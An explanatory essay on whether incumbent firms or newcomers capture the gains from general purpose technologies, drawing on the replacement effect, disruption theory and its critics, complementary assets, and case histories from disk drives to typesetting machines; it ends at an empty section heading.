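# Do incumbents or newcomers capture the gains from general purpose technologies?

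## What counts as an incumbent, a newcomer and a captured gain?

A general purpose technology is one that spreads to most sectors of an economy, keeps improving, and makes further innovation easier. Steam power, electricity and information technology are the standard examples, and many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join them. Economists and historians have long disagreed about whether the firms already in business when such a technology arrives tend to gain more from it than the new firms founded to exploit it. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter supplied arguments for both sides. His early work, from 1911, treated the individual founder as central to innovation, while his *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) gave that role to the large established firm.

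Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from using different definitions. Two people can agree on every number in an episode and still name different winners, because one looks at sales and the other at profits, or because one classes a company as an incumbent and the other classes it as a newcomer.

### General purpose technologies and their dates

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the usual criteria for a general purpose technology in the mid-1990s. The technology should spread to most sectors, get better and cheaper over time, and make it easier to invent new products and processes. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, checked electricity against all three with American data. Every branch of manufacturing they examined adopted it, and by 1929 nearly 70 percent of households were connected. The price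 of electricity relative to other consumer prices fell about tenfold over the twentieth century. Electricity also led to further inventions, such as the household appliances that followed the spread of small separate motors after 1915.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each criterion for a general purpose technology to some extent. Their two main cases have different strengths. Electricity spread more evenly across sectors, while the relative price of computing fell by a factor of about 10,000. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, judged that AI likely qualifies, and that it is also a new method of invention.

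General purpose technologies have no clear start date. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 and opened a large central power station in New York in 1882, yet factories barely used electricity for another decade. Mainframe computers were used to forecast a presidential election in 1952. Jovanovic and Rousseau therefore proposed a rule for dating each era. They ranked sectors by how heavily each uses the technology, took the median sector, and started the era in the year the technology's share there reached one percent. Electricity's era began in 1894, based on its share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing sectors. Information technology's began in 1971, based on the share of computers and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors. Those years happen to coincide with the first hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls and Intel's first microprocessor. An era ends when the adoption curve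 flattens, which happened around 1929 for electrification. The curve for information technology had not flattened when they wrote.

The rule is rough. Jovanovic and Rousseau do not insist that one percent is the right figure, and one percent of horsepower is a different quantity from one percent of capital. But the rule gives both eras a common threshold, which most histories lack.

The dates are not a way to sort firms into old and new. Intel was founded in 1968, three years before the era that its chip is used to date, and Edison's electrical businesses were older than 1894, but neither was an incumbent in any useful sense. A firm is an incumbent in relation to a market, and its age matters only insofar as it affects the firm's position in that market.

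### Incumbents, newcomers and diversifying entrants

An incumbent is a firm already established in the market that the new technology enters or threatens, as gas lighting companies were when electric light arrived. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) offers a definition that researchers can apply product by product, in which an incumbent is a firm that made and sold the generation of products immediately before the radical innovation. The paper also separates incumbency from size. A small gas company is an incumbent in lighting and a giant chemical company is not, although incumbents tend to be large because firms that survive tend to grow.

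All other firms are outsiders, and many accounts fail to distinguish between two kinds. A newcomer is a firm founded to exploit the new technology, with no earlier business to protect. A diversifying entrant is an established firm that arrives from a different industry, as American radio makers did when they began to make television sets. Apple, more recently, was 31 years old and had about 18,000 employees when it launched the iPhone in 2007, so the leading phone makers lost to an outsider but not to a start-up. The distinction matters because the more closely a firm's existing resources resemble what an industry requires, the more likely it is to enter that industry, and to survive and prosper there (Helfat and Lieberman, 2002, *The birth of capabilities*).

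Researchers often cannot make this distinction with large datasets. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that new firms invest relatively more during both eras, but one of their measures of entry was new stock market listings. By that measure, a company that operated privately for forty years before listing looks as new as one that lists soon after its founding.

Some firms are hard to classify. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the model Claude, is a newcomer by ordinary tests because it was founded in 2021 to build AI, but older technology firms hold very large stakes in it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put the two firms' combined holding at about 28 percent, worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Microsoft had committed a further $5 billion and the chip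 maker Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Anthropic prospers, the gains will go to at least four established firms as well as to a newcomer.

Mergers also make it harder to tell newcomers from incumbents. General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919, so RCA was new by founding date. But it took over the business of an existing company, Marconi Wireless of America. According to San José State University's history of the firm, David Sarnoff, who would lead RCA in the following decades, came with those assets. In this case, the origin of the assets and people is a better guide than the founding date, so RCA belongs with the established firms.

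A firm's class can change over time. Microsoft was a newcomer to personal computing in 1975 and an incumbent in software when the internet reached the public twenty years later. A claim such as "newcomers won the computer era" is therefore incomplete without the market and the year. Chandy and Tellis quote a newspaper's summary of the typewriter business as an example of the conventional wisdom they set out to test. In that summary, leadership passed from Remington to Underwood, then to IBM, to Wang with the word processor, and to Microsoft, and no leader ever pioneered the next stage. The summary deserves some suspicion, because IBM had sold electric typewriters since the 1930s and so was no newcomer when it brought out its "golf-ball" machine in 1961.

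### Where gains arise and how to measure them

The gains from a general purpose technology can go to three groups. The first is the firms that supply the technology, such as the makers of generators and motors. The second is the firms that own what the technology depends on, which economists call complementary assets, such as patents, factories, distribution, customers and licences, or chips and data centres in the case of AI. The third is the users, such as a textile mill that replaces its steam engine or a household that buys a washing machine. Users can gain more than all the producers combined.

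Why should the second group get anything? Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, offers a simple model of the problem. Let invention A be worth V(A) to its inventor if it stands alone, and suppose that it costs r to develop. A second invention, B, works well with A, and the pair together produce an additional value V(A,B) that neither could produce alone. The inventor of A receives only a share of that, λ. If k is the probability, as that inventor sees it, that a partner such as B exists and will turn out to fit, then the expected return to inventing A is

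V(A) − r + k × λ × V(A,B).

For a general purpose technology, the last term is the largest, because most of the technology's value lies in uses that other people have yet to invent. Bresnahan leaves open how the parties settle λ. They might bargain over patents, or one might sell the other an essential input, in which case the input's price determines the split. He rules out a bargain in advance because the two inventors may never have heard of each other. They therefore divide the value after A's inventor has spent r, and the split depends on how much each needs the other at that point. The model doesn't require λ to match each side's contribution. The two shares can also add up to less than the whole, since bargaining can waste some of the value.

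Creating value is different from capturing it. Value capture is the part of an innovation's benefit that a given party keeps, as profit, wages, rent or lower prices. Having power is different from both and needs its own measure.

Four measures are in common use:

- Profit is revenue less costs over some period.
- Market value is what investors would pay for the whole company, and so depends on the profits they expect in future. The two can be far apart. Fortune gave Anthropic's valuation in June 2026 as $965 billion, and the company's share-sale filing that October disclosed very large losses.
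- Market share is a firm's part of total sales, and it changes with where one draws the market's edges.
- Control over how the technology is used means deciding what it does, who may have it and on what terms.

An invented case shows how badly measures of captured gains can disagree. Alder is the only maker of warehouse equipment in its country, and investors value it at 15 times its annual profit. A new firm, Birch, introduces a warehouse robot and outsells Alder five years later. But every robot needs a sensor that only Alder can make. Birch pays Alder $300 million a year for sensors that cost Alder $100 million to produce, and after $570 million of other costs Birch has $30 million left. Alder earns $200 million on sensors and another $40 million on its old equipment. Investors still value Alder at 15 times its profit, but they value Birch at over 200 times its profit because they expect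 it to grow enormously.

| | Alder before | Alder after | Birch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales to warehouses | $1,000 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| Market share | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Annual profit | $100 million | $240 million | $30 million |
| Market value | $1.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $7 billion |
| Decides what the robots may do | – | No | Yes |

Alder's annual profit has risen by $140 million, which is more than four times everything Birch earns. Yet someone who looked only at sales or share prices would conclude that Birch had beaten Alder.

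Now suppose Alder had bought 40 percent of Birch early on, in non-voting shares. That stake is worth $2.8 billion and brings Alder's total to $6.4 billion, an increase of $4.9 billion. Birch's other owners hold $4.2 billion. Leaving aside what each side paid in, the incumbent's shareholders have gained more than the newcomer's other owners, even though Birch is still the more valuable company. The stake reverses the result measured by market value, although neither firm makes or sells anything different.

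The warehouses that use the robots have gained more than either Alder or Birch. If faster handling and fewer breakages leave them $500 million a year better off after paying for the robots, the total yearly gain is $670 million. The warehouses keep about three quarters of it, Alder about a fifth, and Birch, which invented the robot, less than 5 percent.

### Why profit and control can part

In the example, Alder took most of the producers' profit and had no say over the robots. Real firms make such arrangements deliberately, because company law lets a business sell a claim on its earnings without selling a vote. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares with full economic rights but generally no votes, while an entity called Founder LLC was to have 50.1 percent of the voting power. The two firms would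 own more than a quarter of any future profit but could not outvote the founders. Fortune reported that a contract also caps Google's stake at 15 percent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a public benefit corporation, which further weakens the link between profit and control because directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

A party can also want control without wanting the profit. RCA was created in 1919 partly to keep American radio communications out of foreign hands, since a British company backed Marconi Wireless of America. General Electric bought out the British interest, which gave the sellers money and moved control over American radio to the United States.

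Votes are only one source of control. Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI of their own, as Lichtenberg pointed out. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That sum is revenue for the lessors rather than profit, because they have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of it. But a company with commitments that large has to consider what its lessors want, whether or not they can vote. Their influence depends on the terms of the leases, and most of all on how easily Anthropic could switch suppliers.

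## Why might a new technology favour newcomers?

Schumpeter gave the best-known description of new products and firms replacing old ones, which he called creative destruction. In his early work, he observed that stagecoach owners had generally not built the railways. They had money, customers and knowledge of transport, so something must have kept them from doing it.

Economists and management researchers disagree about why a new technology might favour newcomers. An incumbent might have too little to gain from the new technology, lack the skills to make it work, or have its money tied up in the old one. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School blamed the incumbent's best customers. The reason matters for predicting the outcome, because a firm that lacks a motive will probably act once a rival threatens it, while a firm that lacks the skills may fail however hard it tries.

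### The replacement effect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a rational reason for incumbents to hold back from a new technology. An incumbent already profits from the old technology. If it introduces the new one, some of the new profit replaces profit it would have earned anyway, so it gains less than a newcomer would. Economists call this the replacement effect, or cannibalisation.

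Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from the old technology and would earn 150 if it alone had the new one. If a newcomer introduces the new technology instead, the two firms compete, and the newcomer earns 60 and the incumbent 40. An incumbent that expects no rival gains 150 − 100 = 50 by innovating. The newcomer starts from nothing and gains 60. If the technology costs 55 to develop, the newcomer will develop it and the incumbent will not, even though the incumbent would earn 150 with it and the newcomer only 60.

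The assumption that the incumbent has no rival in sight matters, because an incumbent that expects a newcomer also has a motive to pre-empt it. The ranking depends on the newcomer's profit too. If competition from the old product limited that profit to 40, the incumbent's gain of 50 would be larger. Arrow studied inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. *Product Innovation Incentives* examines new products that sell alongside old ones, and finds that his ranking can reverse. A monopolist that owns both products can set their prices together, whereas a newcomer has to compete against the old one. In the paper's model, the monopolist has the stronger incentive whenever the new product is better than the old one.

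The replacement effect also shrinks, in relative terms, as the new technology becomes more valuable. Suppose an incumbent earns a profit of 100, and an invention would let its owner take the whole market. If the invention earns 150, an outsider who invents it gains 150, but the incumbent gains only 50 because it loses its old profit. If the invention earns 1,500, the outsider gains 1,500 and the incumbent 1,400, so the outsider gains only 7 percent more. The effect is strongest where a technology modestly improves on something an incumbent already sells. A general purpose technology will do that in some markets and not in others. Electric light competed directly with gas light, but electric washing machines took hardly any business from the gas companies.

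### Skills that lose their value

Some incumbents want the new technology but cannot make it work. In 1986 the management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided major technical changes into two kinds. Competence-enhancing changes build on what existing firms know, while competence-destroying changes demand skills and knowledge those firms lack. Tushman and Anderson expected competence-destroying changes to bring in more new firms and drive out more old ones.

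They tested this on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers, and AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* reports that the data supported their basic hypotheses. But the airlines went through no competence-destroying change, so the evidence on that kind of change comes from only two industries.

Firms can also acquire skills they lack by hiring people or buying another company. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two technological breaks in the search for anticancer drugs, argues that an incumbent's research performance depends on how much of its old knowledge has become obsolete and how easily it can acquire the new knowledge. Even an incumbent that falls behind in research may keep its market share if it owns the right complementary assets.

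Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark showed in 1990 that much smaller technical changes can cause incumbents to fail. They studied what they called architectural innovation, which changes how a product's parts fit together but leaves the parts themselves mostly unchanged. Firms tend to have a team for each main component of their product. Engineers learn which other teams they need to talk to and which problems they can safely ignore. Much of this knowledge is unwritten habit. These habits save time while the design is stable, but when it changes, they lead engineers to overlook the interactions that now matter.

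Henderson and Clark studied the photolithographic aligner, a machine that shines light through a patterned mask to print circuits onto silicon wafers. In the early "contact" aligners, the mask touched the wafer, which damaged both. "Proximity" aligners left a narrow gap. They used nearly the same parts, but their accuracy now depended on how the mechanism that set the gap worked with the rest of the machine. Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of contact aligners, treated the gap as a small addition to its existing design, and its proximity machines performed badly. When Kasper's engineers examined a better machine from Canon, they dismissed it as a copy of their own.

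Kasper was typical in not neglecting the new technology. In a follow-up study of the same industry, summarised in AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, Henderson found that established firms invested heavily in new technology but got less out of it than newcomers did. Where an innovation was incremental in economic terms, the established firms outspent the newcomers and were still much less effective. The replacement effect cannot account for this, since it predicts that incumbents will spend less and has no bearing on how well they spend.

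*The Other Disruption* (2017) argues that architectural change is more dangerous to incumbents than anything Christensen described. Its example is the iPhone, which forced other phone makers to redesign their production from scratch. According to the article, only "newer entrants" such as Samsung seriously challenged it. Samsung is an awkward example of a newcomer, since it had sold mobile phones since the late 1980s. The article also concedes that some incumbents survive repeated architectural changes and that a few thrive on them.

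### Capital and contracts tied to the old method

An incumbent has usually paid for its equipment already, so it can have less reason than a newcomer to adopt a new technology. Suppose an old-style factory costs 6 per unit to run, a new-style factory costs 4, and building either kind costs a further 3 per unit. A newcomer has to build a factory either way, so it compares 6 + 3 = 9 with 4 + 3 = 7 and builds the new kind. An incumbent that already owns an old factory compares the 6 it costs to keep running it with the 7 it would cost to build and run a new one, and keeps the old one. Both have chosen the cheaper option, and the newcomer adopts the new technology first.

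A newcomer can adopt a technology first without winning. At a price of 7, the newcomer only breaks even, while the incumbent takes in 1 more than its running costs on every unit until its old factory wears out. Sunk capital therefore explains why incumbents adopt late better than it explains why they lose. An incumbent that delays may still lose if the newcomer's costs fall with experience in the meantime. The incumbent is in worse trouble if its old business has bills it must pay however little it sells.

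Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh interviewed experts on the histories of dozens of industries for *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), which includes several examples of costs that burden incumbents. American steel companies, sheltered by trade laws, had agreed to labour contracts with expensive health care and pensions. When the trade barriers fell, a shrinking workforce had to support a growing number of retirees. The bookseller Borders could cover the fixed costs of its superstores only if it kept nearly all its customers, so it struggled as soon as Amazon took some of them. Established airlines would have needed different aircraft, staff, airports and gates to copy their low-cost rivals, and one expert thought they were right not to try.

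### Disruption theory and the hard disk drive

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen argued that leading firms often had the money and engineers they needed but failed because their managers did what good managers are supposed to do. They listened to their customers and invested where the returns looked highest.

His main evidence came from makers of hard disk drives, the devices that store a computer's data. Igami (2013), in a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, counted 178 manufacturers over 23 years, during which the standard disk shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Only about half of the firms established in one size ever moved to the next, and those that did were about two years behind the new firms.

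Most of the new drive sizes sold first to a different kind of customer. Mainframe computers used 14-inch drives, minicomputers used 8-inch drives, and the first desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives. Minicomputer makers judged a drive by its capacity, speed and cost per megabyte. By Christensen's figures for 1981, a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte, while a 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte. To a minicomputer maker, the smaller drive was worse. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, and weight and total price were what mattered to someone building a desktop computer.

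Seagate, which had prospered as a newcomer with the 5.25-inch drive, faced the same problem as an incumbent when the 3.5-inch drive arrived. By Christensen's account, its engineers had working prototypes by 1985. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, desktop computer makers, who wanted more capacity in the size they already used. The staff therefore forecast low sales, and managers cancelled the project and put the money into better 5.25-inch drives, which had eager buyers and good margins. Meanwhile Conner Peripherals, whose founders included former Seagate employees, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers.

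Drives of every size gained capacity each year, and Christensen argued that capacity grew faster than users' needs. Once a 3.5-inch drive held enough for an ordinary desktop computer, the extra capacity of a larger drive was worth little, and buyers in the main market began to choose by size, reliability and price. By the time the established firms responded, the newcomers had years of experience making smaller drives.

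Christensen called this pattern disruptive innovation. The new product starts out worse on the measures that main customers value, takes hold in a low-end or new market, and improves until it displaces the leaders. He called improvements on the established measures "sustaining" innovations, and found that incumbents usually led in those, even when the engineering was very difficult. Unlike Tushman and Anderson, he argued that incumbents had adequate skills but poor methods of deciding what to fund.

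### The theory against its own cases

In *The Disruption Machine* (2014), an essay for *The New Yorker*, the American historian Jill Lepore re-examined Christensen's original examples and argued that his histories were selective. Slate (2014) called this re-examination the most substantive part of the essay. It covers four industries in which Christensen had described profitable incumbents losing to disruptive technologies: disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel. Seagate, his main example of an incumbent that lost, had bought Conner in 1996 and was still one of the leading makers of disk drives when Lepore wrote.

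Lepore's objection is partly about when to count the winners. In the late 1980s, newcomers appeared to have beaten Seagate, but ten years later Seagate appeared to have won. An industry expert told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate did overlook the 3.5-inch drive and lose its lead for a time, but that it and its competitors responded well to most threats of this kind.

Christensen was furious. Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen* reported that he agreed people used the word "disruption" far too loosely, but he accused Lepore of dishonesty and of ignoring his later work. In an interview excerpted on MyHub, he said that a theory develops "in a process, not an event". Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* defended him on similar grounds, saying the theory had matured under constant questioning. Deloitte had a stake in the debate because it employed Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author.

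Asking critics to address the latest version of a theory is reasonable, but this reply does not explain Seagate's recovery. And if the author amends a theory after each exception, the only fair test is one that fixes the conditions in advance. In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, Danneels had already raised the definition of disruptive technology and the theory's use for prediction as open problems.

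King and Baatartogtokh's survey came close to such a test. They took all 77 examples of disruption from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, and drew four elements of the theory from the books' text. They questioned about 80 experts, at least one for each case. According to Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange (2017), 58 percent were academics, and the rest were authors of book-length histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries. The experts answered anonymously, and the interviewers did not mention disruption until the end.

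| Element of the theory | Cases where experts saw it (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond but failed to do so | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The seven included Salesforce.com, Amazon and Intuit's QuickBooks. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) remarked that the survey takes a very literal view of the theory, and requiring all four elements at once is a strict standard. Even so, seven is a weak result, because between four and five cases would have had all four elements if the elements had been scattered at random. Christensen described a chain of causes in which each element leads to the next, which should have produced far more overlap. The second element is usually the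 missing one. Christensen argued that customers leave the old product because it has become better than they need, but the experts saw this in fewer than a quarter of the cases.

Incumbents floundered in 48 of the 77 cases, so the survey doesn't show that they usually win. The proportion among all new technologies is probably lower, because Christensen and Raynor picked these cases as examples of disruption. The survey is stronger evidence against Christensen's explanation than against the idea that newcomers often come out ahead. In 30 cases the experts doubted that the incumbents could have responded. National postal services, for instance, lacked the skills to run an email business, and accreditation rules limited how much online teaching American law schools could offer. Tushman and Anderson's theory fits the postal case better than Christensen's does, and regulation explains the law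 school case.

The survey also points to an explanation that requires no theory of how incumbents behave, which is that newcomers outnumber them. In at least 30 percent of the cases, a change such as the building of highways or the arrival of the internet set off a rush to find new business models, and far more newcomers than incumbents took part. Imagine 10 incumbents and 190 newcomers, each with a 5 percent chance of success. On average ten firms will succeed, and nine or ten of them will be newcomers. About 180 newcomers will fail, so a historian who studied only the successes would wrongly conclude that newcomers were better at using the new technology.

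Christensen's forecasts are another test of the theory, and the most awkward failure was in disk drives. He and Joseph Bower warned that firms were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive just as earlier firms had ignored earlier small drives. When an executive at Conner publicly disagreed, they told him that he was making precisely the mistake they had described. The executive was right, and by 2015 the industry had stopped making 1.8-inch drives and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes dominated. Christensen and Raynor also predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging, but those methods improved so quickly that ultrasound remained a specialised tool.

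Later research has narrowed the claim but not settled it. The American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) describes a study that starts from the observation that old and new technologies may coexist, so an incumbent does not always have to switch to survive. *Disruptive Timing*, a recent paper in *Management Science*, accepts that newcomers use disruption to enter markets but notes that scholars still disagree about what counts as disruption. Almost thirty years after Christensen's book, Konno (2026) examined 149 documents on the theory and still saw a need to propose a new definition.

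### How much of the delay came from the replacement effect?

Christensen's disk drive makers may have had a simpler reason to hesitate. A firm that sold 5.25-inch drives would lose some of those sales if it brought out a 3.5-inch drive, while a newcomer had no such sales to lose. The economist Mitsuru Igami used industry records from 1981 to 1998 to measure how much this mattered.

Igami built a model in which each established firm decides every year whether to leave the market, carry on with the old drives, or pay a one-off cost to add the new ones. Potential newcomers decide whether to pay their own one-off cost to enter. He used prices and sales to work out how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and therefore how much the new drives reduced sales of the old ones. He then calculated the profit a firm could expect with any given number of rivals, and looked for the one-off costs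 that would best explain which firms had moved and when.

Igami used the fitted model to simulate what would have happened under different conditions. In the most important simulation, he split every incumbent into two independent firms, one that sold only old drives and one that could launch new drives without considering lost sales of old ones. The incumbents then launched new drives much sooner. In the final version of the study, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Igami concluded that the replacement effect explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. The incumbents lagged even though they had strong motives to pre-empt their rivals and could innovate at substantially lower cost.

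That cost advantage is weaker evidence against the idea of the clumsy incumbent than it seems. In Igami's 2013 draft, the one-off cost was 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for newcomers, in the model's units. But the newcomers' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry as well as the cost of the new drive, and a firm could recover about 4.00 by selling up. Igami pointed out that subtracting this from the newcomers' cost leaves 0.60, which would make newcomers the better innovators.

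The model also assumes that every firm correctly foresees how demand and production costs will develop. Christensen's explanation is that managers at firms like Seagate underestimated the market for small drives, but no firm in Igami's model can make that mistake. The 57 percent is a good estimate of how much the replacement effect would have delayed well-informed firms, but it doesn't rule out that real managers also misjudged the market.

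Igami chose the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly. That made the replacement effect easier to measure and probably larger than usual. A company that sold 8-inch drives to minicomputer makers at first had few sales to lose by offering a 5.25-inch drive to different customers. Yet Igami notes that the other changes of size followed a similar course. If incumbents were just as slow when they had less to lose, something besides the replacement effect was holding them back.

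## Why might a new technology favour incumbents?

The replacement effect holds an incumbent back only while it can count on keeping its old profit. If a rival is about to introduce the new technology, the incumbent will lose some of that profit whatever it does, and may then have more reason to innovate than the newcomer.

### Paying to be first

In the example of the replacement effect, an incumbent with no rival gained only 50 by innovating, as its profit rose from 100 to 150. If a newcomer is certain to arrive, the incumbent would earn 150 by innovating first and 40 by coming second, so it would spend up to 110 to be first. The newcomer would earn 60 by coming first, so it would spend at most 60. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this argument in 1982.

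The incumbent has more to gain than the newcomer whenever its profit from owning both technologies exceeds the combined profit of two competing firms. In the example, 150 is larger than 40 + 60. The condition usually holds because competitors cut prices and so earn less between them than a single seller would. The incumbent would be willing to pay for the technology even if it were worse at research. If it had to spend 80 percent more than the newcomer to make the same progress, it would need 108 to match the newcomer's 60, which is still less than the 110 it would gain by owning both technologies instead of competing (150 − 40).

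This argument depends on the incumbent taking the threat seriously. Let p be the probability that a newcomer arrives if the incumbent does nothing. Doing nothing then earns the incumbent 100 − 60p on average, so innovating gains it 50 + 60p. That exceeds the newcomer's gain of 60 once p is above one in six, so a fairly modest threat is enough. But managers who see no market for the new product, like Seagate's in 1985, will put p close to zero.

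The incumbent's edge also disappears if the new technology makes the old one worthless. A newcomer that took the whole market would earn 150 and leave the incumbent with nothing, so having the new technology would be worth 150 to either firm.

Spending more must also be enough to win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that in Gilbert and Newbery's model, a firm with even a tiny lead can hold off its rivals. If discovery depends on luck and past research gives no head start, no firm can pull ahead, so the firms keep competing until one succeeds. The incumbent may also face several newcomers, each with a different method. If blocking each method costs 55, blocking two uses up the whole 110.

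Salant (1982) also objected, in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, that firms can sell patents. If the newcomer wins the race, the patent is worth 60 to it and 110 to the incumbent, so both do better if the incumbent buys it for, say, 85. The newcomer therefore gains 85 by winning. The incumbent ends up with 150 if it wins and 150 − 85 = 65 if it loses, so it also gains 85 by winning. Neither has a reason to outspend the other, and the firm that is better at research should win. Salant concluded that pre-emptive patenting would then never occur. But the incumbent still ends up owning the technology, because it buys the patent if the newcomer wins.

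### Owning what the invention needs

A head start is worth little if rivals can copy the invention and are better placed to sell it. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose to imitators. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily others can copy the invention, whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, and who owns the complementary assets. These factors partly explain how an inventor and its partners settle λ, the inventor's share of the value they create together, which Bresnahan's model left open.

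An invention is hard to copy when the law protects it well or when the product doesn't reveal how it was made. Coca-Cola can sell its drink while keeping the syrup formula secret, but anyone who reads a description of the simplex algorithm, a method for solving planning problems, can use it. Teece considered strong protection the exception. Patents work fairly well for new chemicals and simple mechanical devices, but competitors can get around many other patents at modest cost.

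An inventor with strong protection against imitation has time to correct its mistakes. Without that protection, its success depends heavily on when the industry settles on a design. In the early years, firms sell very different designs in small numbers, and an imitator can improve on the pioneer's version and set the standard. De Havilland's Comet reached the airlines years before Boeing's 707, but de Havilland had committed itself to producing a flawed design and could not switch to the one that became standard. Once most buyers want the same design, firms compete on price, and those with large factories and wide distribution gain the advantage.

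Teece argued that incumbents could conceivably take all of the profit from an invention if it is easy to copy and they have a monopoly of a specialised complementary asset. Such an asset, like a service network that hospitals already trust, takes years to build and has few substitutes. Some complementary assets give their owners no power. Ordinary equipment can make most of a running shoe, for example, so the inventor of a new shoe can choose among many factories.

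His main example is the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a cross-section of the body. EMI, a British records and electronics company, invented the machine and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI was poorly equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare, both experienced sellers of medical equipment, copied its essential features. Technicare had overtaken EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

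EMI was a large company with its own laboratories, yet it lost to the incumbents when it diversified into their market. But the loss was not inevitable. Teece thought that EMI could probably have found a partner such as Siemens, and new American limits on hospital spending shrank the market in 1977, just as competitors arrived.

Large established firms are more likely than small ones to own the right specialised assets when a new product appears, and Teece uses this to explain their success with unremarkable technology. His theory is hard to use for prediction because someone has to know in advance which asset will be scarce. Teece credited the success of IBM's personal computer to the company's name and its access to shops and software, and he wrote that IBM might have "irreversibly eclipsed" Apple. IBM later sold its personal computer business, and Apple became one of the most valuable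 companies in the world.

Inventors of general purpose technologies find it especially hard to profit from them. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, judged that the pioneers typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. The laser had no obvious application when it appeared around 1960, but shops, hospitals and armies now use it. No inventor could have owned the complementary assets for all those uses. But the value that pioneers don't keep may go to users rather than to the incumbents whose products the technology replaces.

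### Typesetting machines

If complementary assets matter as much as Teece believed, they should protect some incumbents even after the firms' technical skills become obsolete. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, tested this using the history, from 1886 to 1990, of the firms that made typesetting machines, which arranged letters into lines and columns for printers. The first successful machines cast type from molten metal, and Mergenthaler Linotype, Intertype and Monotype came to dominate the industry.

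Three new technologies followed. From 1949, phototypesetters produced text by shining light through images of the letters onto film or photographic paper. From the mid-1960s, newer machines drew letters on a cathode-ray tube from shapes stored as digital data, and from the mid-1970s others drew them with a laser. The makers had been experts in precision mechanics, and now they needed expertise in optics, electronics and software.

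The incumbents did invest in the new technologies, but their machines were often worse than those of their new rivals. In-Plant Impressions described Intertype's Fotosetter of 1949 as essentially a metal-casting machine that photographed the letters instead of casting them. Photon, a new competitor, brought out a much faster machine in 1954. As with Kasper's aligner, the Fotosetter's engineers had fitted a new principle into the machine they already knew how to build. This hurt Kasper's business, but Mergenthaler and Monotype were still selling typesetters in the laser era.

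Tripsas concluded that specialised complementary assets were crucial in protecting the incumbents, and that looking only at their investment or technical skill would have meant misreading the industry. The makers had sales and service networks, long relationships with printers and newspapers, and libraries of typefaces that lasted through successive changes of technology. A newspaper that had used the same typeface for decades wanted its next machine to print it too. The Museum of Printing's *Type Libraries* describes Linotype's collection as dominant between 1920 and 1960.

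Makers of typesetting machines protected their business by deliberately keeping their fonts incompatible. The Lawlers' *Fonts were not always universal* reports that the owner of one company's machine could not buy fonts from any other supplier. It also reports that almost every manufacturer copied its rivals' designs and sold them under similar names, so a newcomer could build a library without drawing every letter itself. Typefaces gave the incumbents time and kept some customers loyal, but they did not keep out newcomers such as Compugraphic, which was founded in 1960 and became one of the leading makers of phototypesetters.

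In the 1980s the software company Adobe launched PostScript, a computer language for describing printed pages. Typotheque's *New Faces* explains that it allowed designers to make and sell fonts independently of any printing machine, and by 1988 anyone with the right desktop tools could produce them. A typeface library became worth less to a manufacturer because it no longer tied customers to the manufacturer's typesetting machines, though it could still earn money by itself. In an interview with UC Santa Barbara, Tripsas recalled discovering that a new company, founded by people who had left Xerox's research centre, had licensed its fonts from Mergenthaler. Some of those typefaces dated from the 1800s.

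### Accumulated capabilities

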